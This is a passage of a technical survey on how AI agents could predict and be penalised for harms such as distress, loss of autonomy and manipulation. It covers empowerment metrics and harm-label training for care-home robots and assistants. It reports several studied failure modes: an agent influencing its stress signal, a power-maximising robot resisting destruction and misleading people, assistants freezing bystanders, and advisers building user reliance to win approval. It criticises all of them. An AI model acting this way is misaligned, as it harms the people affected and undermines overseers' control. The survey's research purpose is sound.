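Differences between people are a problem even when the sensor works well. In McDuff and Kapoor's experiment, two drivers said the task was very stressful and two said it was a little stressful. Rescaling each recording to run from 0 to 1 removed this difference, because every driver's worst moment scored 0. A penalty based on these numbers would treat mild tension in one person the same as fear in another. Lagomarsino and colleagues use each person's resting values, which corrects for naturally faster heart rates but doesn't show how bad a given change feels.

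People's physiological responses can also change with repetition. Poole and Lee report that the brain's error response changes when errors are frequent, so a detector trained on rare mistakes may misread people's responses to an agent that makes many mistakes early in training. In the care home, a resident's pulse might stop rising after a month of living with the fast robot. If she is no longer afraid, the stress penalty should fall. But each fast trip still has a 0.002 probability of injuring someone, so a low stress reading doesn't show that the robot is physically safe.

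Some stress is useful. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that adapted its behaviour to get people to do more exercises, and exercise is supposed to raise the heart rate. In another experiment, a robot reminded people to eat, take medication, go for a walk and use the bathroom. The bathroom reminder took more attempts than the others, perhaps because it made people uncomfortable. A robot that minimised discomfort would drop this reminder, even for someone who needs it. Similarly, a truthful answer about a diagnosis may cause a patient more distress today than a vague one but leave them better prepared.

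Delayed harm is probably the hardest to measure. Pulse and brain signals change within seconds, while an anxiety disorder may take months to appear and may have many causes. Follow-up interviews could detect the disorder, but probably too late to show which of the agent's actions contributed to it.

Better measurement can also reduce people's privacy. McDuff and Kapoor note that a pulse can be measured without contact, so a robot's camera could monitor people without their knowledge. An employer could use the readings to judge which workers cope badly with pressure. A predictor like theirs reduces the need for monitoring because only the four volunteers had to wear a sensor, and afterwards the network needed only the view from the car. However, the penalty is then based on those four people's reactions, whoever the agent affects. Lagomarsino and colleagues' robot adapts to the individual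 worker, who has to wear a chest strap and work in front of a camera.

### Warning signal or penalty

These problems are a good reason to use stress readings only as a warning. When a resident's pulse jumps, the robot could slow down, ask whether she is all right or call a carer. Once the reading returns to normal, the robot gains nothing by pushing it lower, so it has no incentive to barely move, as the car did, or to adopt the robot arm's frustratingly slow setting.

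Distress is itself a harm, as well as a sign of danger. A robot that reacts only after frightening someone may take the same route and frighten her again tomorrow, because its objective includes no penalty for doing so. A warning threshold also misses mild stress that lasts all day without setting off the alarm. And if each alarm slows the robot and reduces its task reward, a learning agent already has an incentive to avoid alarms, either by being gentler or by [influencing the signal itself].

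I would penalise distress only where it exceeds a suitable baseline. Suppose a resident's heart rate is 72 beats a minute at rest, 90 when she walks down the corridor, and 95 when the robot speeds past her on that walk. If the robot is penalised for everything above her resting rate, the penalty covers 23 beats, 18 of them due to walking, so the robot could reduce it most by keeping her in her chair. Using the same walk without the robot as the baseline reduces the penalised rise to 5 beats and removes the incentive to discourage walking. Heart rate alone can't distinguish fright from interest, so the designers would have to ask her how she felt often enough to check that the penalty tracks distress.

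## Measuring and predicting loss of autonomy

A robot could keep a resident uninjured and calm by locking her in her room. Penalties for injury and distress would not apply unless she became upset about it. To penalise the confinement itself, the designers have to measure how much she can still do. Most attempts start from empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

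### Counting what a person can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel that links an agent's actions to what it later senses. In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. For a person, the definition becomes

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

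where A is the action or series of actions she takes, S is the state a fixed number of steps later, and H is uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much her choice of action tells an observer about where things end up. The maximum runs over every way she might choose her actions, so the result depends on what she could do, whatever she usually does.

Suppose a resident can walk from the corridor into any of four rooms. If she is equally likely to choose each one, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will be, and none once he knows her choice, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot locks one door, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, whether the locked room is the bathroom or a cupboard.

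Empowerment depends on how reliably a person's actions determine the outcome, as well as on how many different outcomes are possible. If a robotic wheelchair took its user to one of four rooms at random, whichever button she pressed, she would still visit all four over time, but her empowerment would be zero because her choice of button would not affect where she went.

A designer can turn this into a harm measure by penalising any shortfall from the empowerment she would have had under a baseline. Researchers have mostly used empowerment as a bonus instead. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on

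reward = ordinary reward + weight × the person's empowerment

A bonus for autonomy gives the agent a reason to keep adding to a person's options, while a penalty for lost autonomy falls to zero once the person is as free as she would have been under the baseline.

### Cheaper estimates for training

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation. Ten consecutive choices among five actions give almost 10 million possible sequences, and training requires a new estimate at every step.

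Du and colleagues simulated a person in a small grid with heavy blocks, which an assistant could move without knowing where the person wanted to go. To estimate the person's autonomy, they ran 1,000 random trajectories, counted the distinct end states and took the logarithm. When four blocks surrounded the person in the centre, an assistant using this estimate always succeeded. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from all the squares succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. When it had only two candidates and one was right, the inferring assistant always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8.

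Counting end states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because no two end states are identical. For the video game Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the lander's final position across ten random trials. Twenty people tried to land the craft with the help of a learning copilot. They succeeded 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the empowerment bonus and 17% when it didn't. They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for the control it left them, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions. Variance is a crude proxy for control because noise can also increase it. For example, a slippery floor would raise a person's score by scattering the places where she might end up.

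*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum influence a person could have with the influence of their actual actions, called effective empowerment. The method trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states taken from other moments. The more that knowing the action helps the network do this, the more influence the action had. The method worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over long horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. One condition is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so that reaching the cupboard is as likely a goal as reaching the bathroom.

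Effective empowerment has a serious drawback as a measure of harm because it can miss the loss of options that a person does not currently use. If a resident always heads for the lounge after lunch, her actions at that time never vary, so her effective empowerment is zero. Locking every other door would not lower it, even though she could no longer go elsewhere if she wanted to.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) adapts the idea to assistants that help people write software. Someone typing routine code has little influence over the result, because it is predictable. The method trains the assistant on code that people have already written. The assistant learns to supply the longest next stretch that a language model gives a probability above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The running products are 0.95,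 0.86, 0.68 and 0.27, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant supplies three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn when to stop without anyone labelling its mistakes. But predictability is a poor guide to which decisions people should make themselves. For example, a patient has to sign her own consent form even though her signature is easy to predict.

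### Reaching goals, and whose power counts

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure based on goals instead of information. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of the formulas from stated principles. The robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried, without ever guessing what she wants.

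A goal g is a set of states, such as "she is in the garden". Her capability C(g) is 1 if she has reached the goal. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor, so C(g) is roughly the probability that she gets there, reduced for delay. Her individual power is

I = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals

where ζ is greater than 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she can reach any of four rooms for certain and without delay, her power is 2 bits, as before. If a faulty door system lets her reach whichever room she chooses only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is zero. On this scale, that is as bad as locking three of the four doors.

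Capability depends on a model of how people act. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that a person sometimes follows habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, though not always. It also assumes that the person plans for the worst thing the robot has not ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make promises.

The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people

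where a larger ξ gives more weight to those with least power. With ξ at 1 and only certain options, each person adds 1 divided by her number of options to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. Suppose one resident can reach four rooms and another can reach two. The sum is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Opening a fifth room for the first resident lowers it to 0.70, and opening a third room for the second lowers it to 0.58, so the robot helps the second.

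Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people each have two options, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to a single option. This protection weakens with more people. If three people each have two options, the robot could take away one person's last choice in exchange for giving the other two five options each. The revised paper's general result implies that in a home with 32 residents who each have two options, ξ must be at least 5 to rule out every such trade.

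The last step combines power over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵏ 2^(−ηPₖ))^ρ]

Here Pₖ is everyone's power k steps from now, γ is the robot's discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. A larger η makes the robot avoid periods of low power even if other periods are better, and a larger ρ makes it avoid risk. The robot favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always choose the one with the highest L, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

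Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in simple situations:

- It offers a limited menu. People choose less reliably from long lists, so the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person picks what she wants. With ζ at 2, that is about 6 options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3.
- It asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks her to confirm once. By their formula, this raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice lowers it slightly because each question takes time and she may slip while confirming.
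- It usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would end its help permanently.
- It gives someone the means to hurt herself only if it expects that she very probably won't, since an injury would reduce her power later.

Some of this is clearly useful, and some is worrying. A robot that refuses to be destroyed because it rates its own help highly is dangerous if the rating is wrong. The rule about self-harm could also justify keeping a frail resident away from the stairs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help those people reach more goals.

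The evidence that an agent can learn from this measure comes from one small grid with one simulated person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way without being told where the person was going. Nobody has yet shown that the measure works with real people or in a large environment.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants serve one user and have no reason to consider anyone else nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a bystander, using generated 5×5 grids that contained walls, boxes, the user, the bystander and the assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and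 help them reach it.

The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment throughout each episode and compared it with a baseline in which the assistant acted at random. A bystander counted as disempowered if the trained assistant left her with less. The table gives the share of grids where this happened, with 100 grids for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
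|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a clear difference only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with its predictions about the user. The empowerment estimate already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant that used it gained little from freezing her. In other grids, assistants stood on the bystander's goal or arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

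The random baseline makes some of these results hard to interpret. In one grid, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so leaving her trapped counted as disempowering her, even though she was no worse off than with no assistant. The table also counts affected grids without showing how much each bystander lost.

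One remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 grids by training assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these grids. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached fewer of their goals. Penalizing only the bystander's losses might interfere less with the user's goals, because it wouldn't reward the assistant for giving the bystander extra options. The assistant would still need to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a crowded corridor.

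### Losing control through advice

An assistant can take away control without moving anything. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser's suggestions in a fraction ε of her decisions and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + b × (1 − ε)

where b is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high b.

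The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises with ε because people who already rely on the adviser question it less. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The less helpful answer lowers approval in that round but raises it in every later round, so whether it increases the adviser's total reward depends on how long the relationship lasts.

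In Oberman's example, each reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Reliance does not fade on its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy always gives the helpful answer. With 0.95, it builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. If her reliance resets to zero every 15 rounds, the adviser never starts building it, even at 0.95, but it does if the resets come every 16 rounds.

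Checking messages one at a time cannot prevent this, because no single message changes her behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control she can lose from then on, but doesn't undo the results of earlier advice. Regular resets remove the incentive if they are frequent enough, but Oberman describes a reset as wiping the assistant's memory, which need not change the user's habits.

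The model rests on several simplifications:

- The adviser can recommend anything the person could have done on her own.
- She either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to make a better plan of her own.
- Her goals stay the same, and her skills don't fade from disuse.
- Reliance makes her approve more of the same answer.

The second assumption leaves out one of the main benefits of good advice. Oberman also measures power by what a person could guarantee if the adviser gave the worst possible advice, so even a patient who relies on an honest doctor loses power, although Oberman counts the doctor's help as a separate benefit. The model is a convincing argument that safety can depend on the length of a relationship, but it can't show how much reliance real assistants build.

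### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It uses language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the paper mostly rates the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

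About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as confirming a delusion. Severe cases of handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the model were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

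The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the model drafted, and regretted it at once. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the model.

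The classifier is a weak point. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those the human rated severe.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on the advice and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not clearly change the share of disempowering ones. Penalty designers therefore can't rely on training for approval to prevent this harm, and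 a cost model for it would need labels other than the user's immediate reaction.

### Where a count of options goes wrong

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues for using empowerment to align AI. It suggests that almost anyone would want more health, wealth and power as options, whatever else they value. Zhao objects that people often give up options on purpose, as when tourists board a submarine or environmentalists volunteer to be tied to a tree. An agent that maximised their empowerment would try to stop them.

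One reply is that empowerment should represent only people's long-term interests, with a separate model of what they want now. Zhao answers that somebody then has to decide where the long term begins. An agent with a short horizon ignores lasting losses, while one with a long horizon never lets people spend their money, because savings keep more options open.

Goal-based measures handle voluntary restrictions better, because being restricted can itself be one of a person's goals. Suppose a resident who is trying to smoke less asks the robot to lock up her cigarettes until evening. She can more reliably get through the afternoon without smoking if the robot can refuse her later, so its promise increases her power in one way and reduces it in another. A penalty can also exempt restrictions that she requested. But if she asks for the cigarettes back before evening, the robot must either make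 its promise worthless by returning them or override what she now says she wants.

A helper can also protect its user's options so much that she can't finish anything. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues found that if the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering leaves the craft more places to go than landing does. This experiment supports Zhao's conclusion that empowerment isn't safe to maximise.

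Ordinary assistance can also fail in this way. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a copilot with no empowerment bonus prevented people from landing in 13.8% of trials. A version that intervened selectively reduced this to 0.1% and raised successful landings from 68% to 92%. Penalising only losses from a baseline should also help. If the baseline is what the pilot would have done alone, the options she gives up by landing don't count against the copilot, so it has no incentive to keep her in the air.

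The bathroom and the cupboard are harder to deal with because empowerment doesn't measure what each option is worth. Empowerment also depends on how finely the robot's map divides the world. If the map lists eight spots in the cupboard as separate destinations, locking the cupboard looks far worse than locking the bathroom.

Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could weight each goal in the sum by how likely a person is to have it. The weights could also reflect importance. Suppose the bathroom has a weight of 5, the bedroom and lounge 1 each, and the cupboard 0.1. Locking the bathroom then lowers empowerment by 1.76 bits, and locking the cupboard lowers it by 0.02. Choosing weights brings back some of the guesswork about people's wants that empowerment was supposed to avoid, but rough weights seem much better than equal ones, since designers can tell that a resident needs the bathroom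 without knowing her well.

Manipulation is the most serious problem, because it can leave every option open. If the robot persuades a resident that the garden is dangerous, she can still walk through the unlocked door, so her empowerment is unchanged. Effective empowerment would fall as her behaviour became more uniform, but it would fall just as much if she had simply come to prefer her room.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI system trained to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because that can be easier than meeting them. In their simulations, a system that could affect people's values changed them drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They suggest a hard limit on how much a system may influence values, and a separate penalty for lost agency.

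Such a limit must distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The categories Sharma and colleagues use are a start, because they cover the accuracy of a person's beliefs as well as what she can do. In the garden example, the designers could check whether the robot's warning was true. If the path is icy, a resident who stays indoors after hearing the warning has not lost autonomy to the robot, even though a false warning would have produced the same behaviour.

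## Collecting harm labels and training the predictor

To predict any of these harms, a model needs labelled examples, each pairing a situation with the harm that followed or with someone's judgement of it. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The formula for the loss depends on the kind of label. In the table, p is the predicted probability of harm, f the predicted severity, r the predicted number of incidents per trip and c the predicted cost of an output. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

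| Source of labels | What the label records | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | n incidents in m trips | m × r − n × log r |
| Yes/no judgements | y = 1 for harm, 0 for no harm | −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) |
| Severity scores | A number s | (s − f)² |
| Pairwise judgements | Which of two outputs is more harmful | −log σ(c(worse) − c(safer)) |
| Demonstrations | The path a careful person chose | −log of the predicted probability of that path |
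| A judging model | Its estimate q of the probability of harm | −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) |

If a care home logs 4 falls in 2,000 trips, the first loss is smallest at a predicted rate of 0.2%. The formula requires the number of trips, which hospital records don't include. The log must also be complete, because if staff report only half the falls, the model learns half the true rate.

The yes/no loss, cross-entropy, grows without limit as the model's probability for a harm that did occur approaches zero, so it heavily penalizes confident misses. For severity scores, squared error trains the model to predict the average severity. Absolute error would train it to predict the median, which is zero whenever fewer than half of similar trips cause harm, so the model would probably never predict harm.

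Demonstrations help when people avoid a harm without being able to state the rule. Suppose a carer with a medicine trolley takes the long way round the lounge on 9 trips out of 10, although the route through it is quicker. Assume the quick route has a value of 10 and the long one 8, and that she chooses each with probability proportional to e^(value − penalty), where the penalty is for disturbing people in the lounge and applies only to the quick route. The penalty that best fits her choices is then 2 + log 9 ≈ 4.2. This inference fails if she has another reason to take the long route, such as a friend who sits along it.

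Having a model judge harm is the cheapest way to get labels, but the predictor learns the model's mistakes. Even the best models that Jindal and colleagues tested often misjudged how an action would change the risk, so designers should compare a sample of the model's labels with human labels before training on the rest.

### Comparing two outputs

For language models, it is often easier to say which of two answers is more harmful than to score either one. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out the standard way to train a cost model on such comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden cost c, and that the odds of a judge picking A over B as the more harmful answer are e^c(A) to e^c(B). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing top and bottom by e^c(A) gives

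probability of picking A = e^c(A) / (e^c(A) + e^c(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c(A) − c(B))) = σ(c(A) − c(B))

If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of these terms. The costs that maximise a product also minimise the sum of its negative logarithms, so the loss is

−Σ log σ(c(worse) − c(safer))

If the model assigns harm scores of 2 and 1 to a pair of answers, it predicts that 73% of judges would call the first one more harmful. The loss is 0.31 if the first answer is labeled more harmful and 1.31 if the second is.

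Only differences in cost affect this loss, and both answers in a pair normally respond to the same question, so adding 5 to the cost of every answer to one question leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether the safer answer is acceptable, or whether the worst answer about headaches is more harmful than the best answer about overdoses. This is a problem for training methods that try to keep the average cost below zero, such as Safe RLHF. One solution is to ask judges whether each answer is harmful in itself, then add −log σ(c) to the loss for each harmful answer and −log σ(−c) for each harmless one.

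The gap between the learned costs of two outcomes also reflects how consistently people agree on which is worse, rather than how much worse it is. Nearly everyone would call a bruise worse than no injury, and a death worse than a bruise, so a predictor trained on these comparisons could learn equally large gaps for both. A harm penalty depends on the size of each harm, so comparisons alone are an unreliable basis for one.

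### Blocking harm before it happens

Most yes/no labels require somebody to get hurt or nearly hurt. Saunders and colleagues avoided this in their Atari experiment, where a person blocked catastrophic actions until a classifier could take over. They slowed the games down so the person had time to replace each dangerous action with a safe one. Each frame therefore produced a label, blocked or allowed, without a catastrophe. The classifier learned from these labels by minimising cross-entropy. It blocked any action that scored above a threshold. Designers can set this threshold very low at first and then raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

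The classifier worked perfectly in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it was shooting one's own barriers. The agent could avoid either at the last moment, so the person only had to recognise the danger and needed no skill at the game. The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe attempted by agents that were not in its training data, including one agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

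In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. Saunders and colleagues found that after 16 million frames, the agent had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. An early version of the classifier didn't recognise this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

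The researchers then looked through the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This is only one case, but it suggests checking existing labels before collecting more.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as

time per label × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

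For Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Attempts were this frequent because the agent started with no knowledge of the game. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Labelling would also be slow in a care home, which can't start with a robot that often attempts harm just to collect examples faster.

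Later methods also learn from the timing of an intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a person takes over, so the person's correction doesn't have to be good. But people also take over when a robot is making no progress. A harm predictor trained on takeovers would need a record of the reason for each one, or it would learn to treat getting stuck as harmful.

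### Asking about behaviour that never happened

People can also label behaviour that no agent has carried out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), from Berkeley and DeepMind, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. The method learns a simulator from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate sequences of events, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of classifiers learns to predict the labels. The predicted reward is the average of three fixed rewards, one for each label, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities.

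ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence:

- those on which the classifiers disagree
- those with a high predicted reward, so that the person can spot bad behaviour that the model has mistaken for good
- those with a low predicted reward, which add unsafe examples that would be rare in ordinary data
- those least like anything the person has already labelled

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterwards. The ReQueST model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Models trained only on labels from real movement identified none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that real movement would rarely reach the trap. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so the test provides little evidence about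 how well the method works with human judges.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent collected apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, while trying not to fall. Labelling took another 10 hours. For each simulated clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good or dangerous each moment was, and the reward model learned to reproduce the curves.

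The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls were all contractors' mistakes. Leaving recordings of those falls out of the data didn't make the agent significantly less safe, probably because the contractors had also given lower scores to positions near the edge. Curves worked much better than the three simple labels. With the labels, the agent ate barely one apple, since only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating any.

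Some harms happen without warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The person labelling also has to recognise the danger, and the simulator has to show it. Simulating injuries to people could be a serious obstacle, because the video models that Lai and colleagues tested often left out the accident.

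### From single events to later harm

A robot that needs several steps to stop has to predict a collision before it happens, but a collision label marks only the moment of impact. A safety critic provides this prediction by estimating the probability of later harm, given the current state s and action a. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic using only labels that mark individual states as unsafe.

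Let I(s) be 1 if harm occurs in state s and 0 otherwise, and suppose the episode ends at the first harm. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of harm now or later. If I(s) is 1, Q is 1. If I(s) is 0, any harm must come from the next state onwards, so Q equals the average value of Q over the possible next states s′ and actions a′. One equation covers both cases:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

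The discount factor γ is 1 in this argument, but designers often set it slightly lower. The agent can't calculate the average exactly, but every recorded step provides one sample of it. Training therefore minimises

[Q(s, a) − (I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × Q̄(s′, a′))]²

where Q̄ is an older copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

Suppose the medicine robot meets a resident half the time when it turns a certain corner, and one in ten of those meetings leads to a collision at the next step. Only the collision has a label of 1. With γ at 1, repeated updates carry this label back to the meeting, which gets a value of 0.1, and then to the corner, which gets 0.05. With γ at 0.9, the values are 0.09 and about 0.04.

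Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) explain in *Recovery RL* that Q is the true probability of future harm only when γ is 1. The episode must also end at the first harm, because otherwise Q could count several harms and exceed 1.

Q also depends on how the agent behaves after the action. In data from an early, reckless policy, a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the critic on episodes in which the agent can choose only actions that the critic rates below a risk limit.

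The critic still needs examples of harm. Srinivasan and colleagues get them from a practice environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation. Thananjeyan and colleagues start with a small set of deliberate, controlled violations. The designers of the medicine robot could drive it into a padded dummy. When examples are scarce, designers can also train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does. This makes exploration safer but would make a harm penalty too large.

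*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each state by whether the robot fails within a fixed window of future steps. It trains its critic directly on these labels with cross-entropy. Failures late in the window count for less, because their connection to the current state is less certain. In simulations of a four-legged robot, longer windows were better at catching failures that develop slowly, but they were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious.

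This kind of label can be wrong when a recording stops early. If a recording ends ten steps before a collision, its last steps are labeled safe. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains agents on a signal that only marks failure, counts such cases as survival and lists this as a limitation.

### When harm is rare

Suppose 0.2% of trips cause harm, as when the medicine robot drives fast. A detector catches 95% of the harmful trips (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 trips, it flags 190 of the 200 harmful ones and 4,990 of the 99,800 harmless ones. Only 190 of its 5,180 alarms, or 3.7%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.8%.

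These alarms can still be useful. If stopping reduces the robot's reward by 2 units and prevents an injury with a penalty of 2,000, the robot should stop whenever the probability of injury is above 0.1%, so it should stop for an alarm that is right 3.7% of the time.

But a penalty has to use the 3.7%, which makes it about 73 per alarm. Subtracting the full 2,000 at every alarm would penalize the robot by an average of 104 per trip, when the expected harm warrants a penalty of only 4.

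Rare harm also makes training harder, because a model that never predicts harm is correct on 99.8% of trips. The usual remedy is reweighting, which counts each harmful example k times in the loss. Ju and colleagues do something similar by storing safe and unsafe examples separately and drawing a fixed share of each training batch from each set. Otherwise, the batches would contain fewer failures as the robot improved, and the critic could become worse at recognizing them.

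Weighting harmful trips k times as heavily as harmless ones multiplies the predicted odds of harm by k, so the predicted probabilities are too high. In this example, k must be 499 to give harmful and harmless trips equal total weight. To correct a prediction of 95%, the designer converts it to odds of 19 to 1 and divides by 499, which gives odds of 0.038 to 1, or a probability of 3.7%.

The designers also need to check calibration on data the model hasn't seen. They sort the predictions into groups and compare the average prediction in each group with how often harm occurred. If the two differ, they can replace each prediction with σ(a × z + b), where z is the model's output before conversion to a probability, and choose a and b to fit held-out data. Checking calibration takes data from many trips. At a true rate of 0.2%, 10,000 trips produce about 20 injuries, and the measured rate could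 fall anywhere from about 0.11% to 0.29% by chance.

A predictor that assigns the average harm rate to every trip can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives the robot no basis for choosing one action over another. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Lower scores are better.

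*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) extends this score to predictions that a model updates during an episode. The paper reports tests of predictors of whether a robot would complete its task. Training each prediction to match the next one, as a safety critic does, generally gave better scores than training every prediction on the final outcome with cross-entropy. In one test with a real robot arm, this method improved the score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.344 to 0.192, though in a few other comparisons the score got slightly worse.

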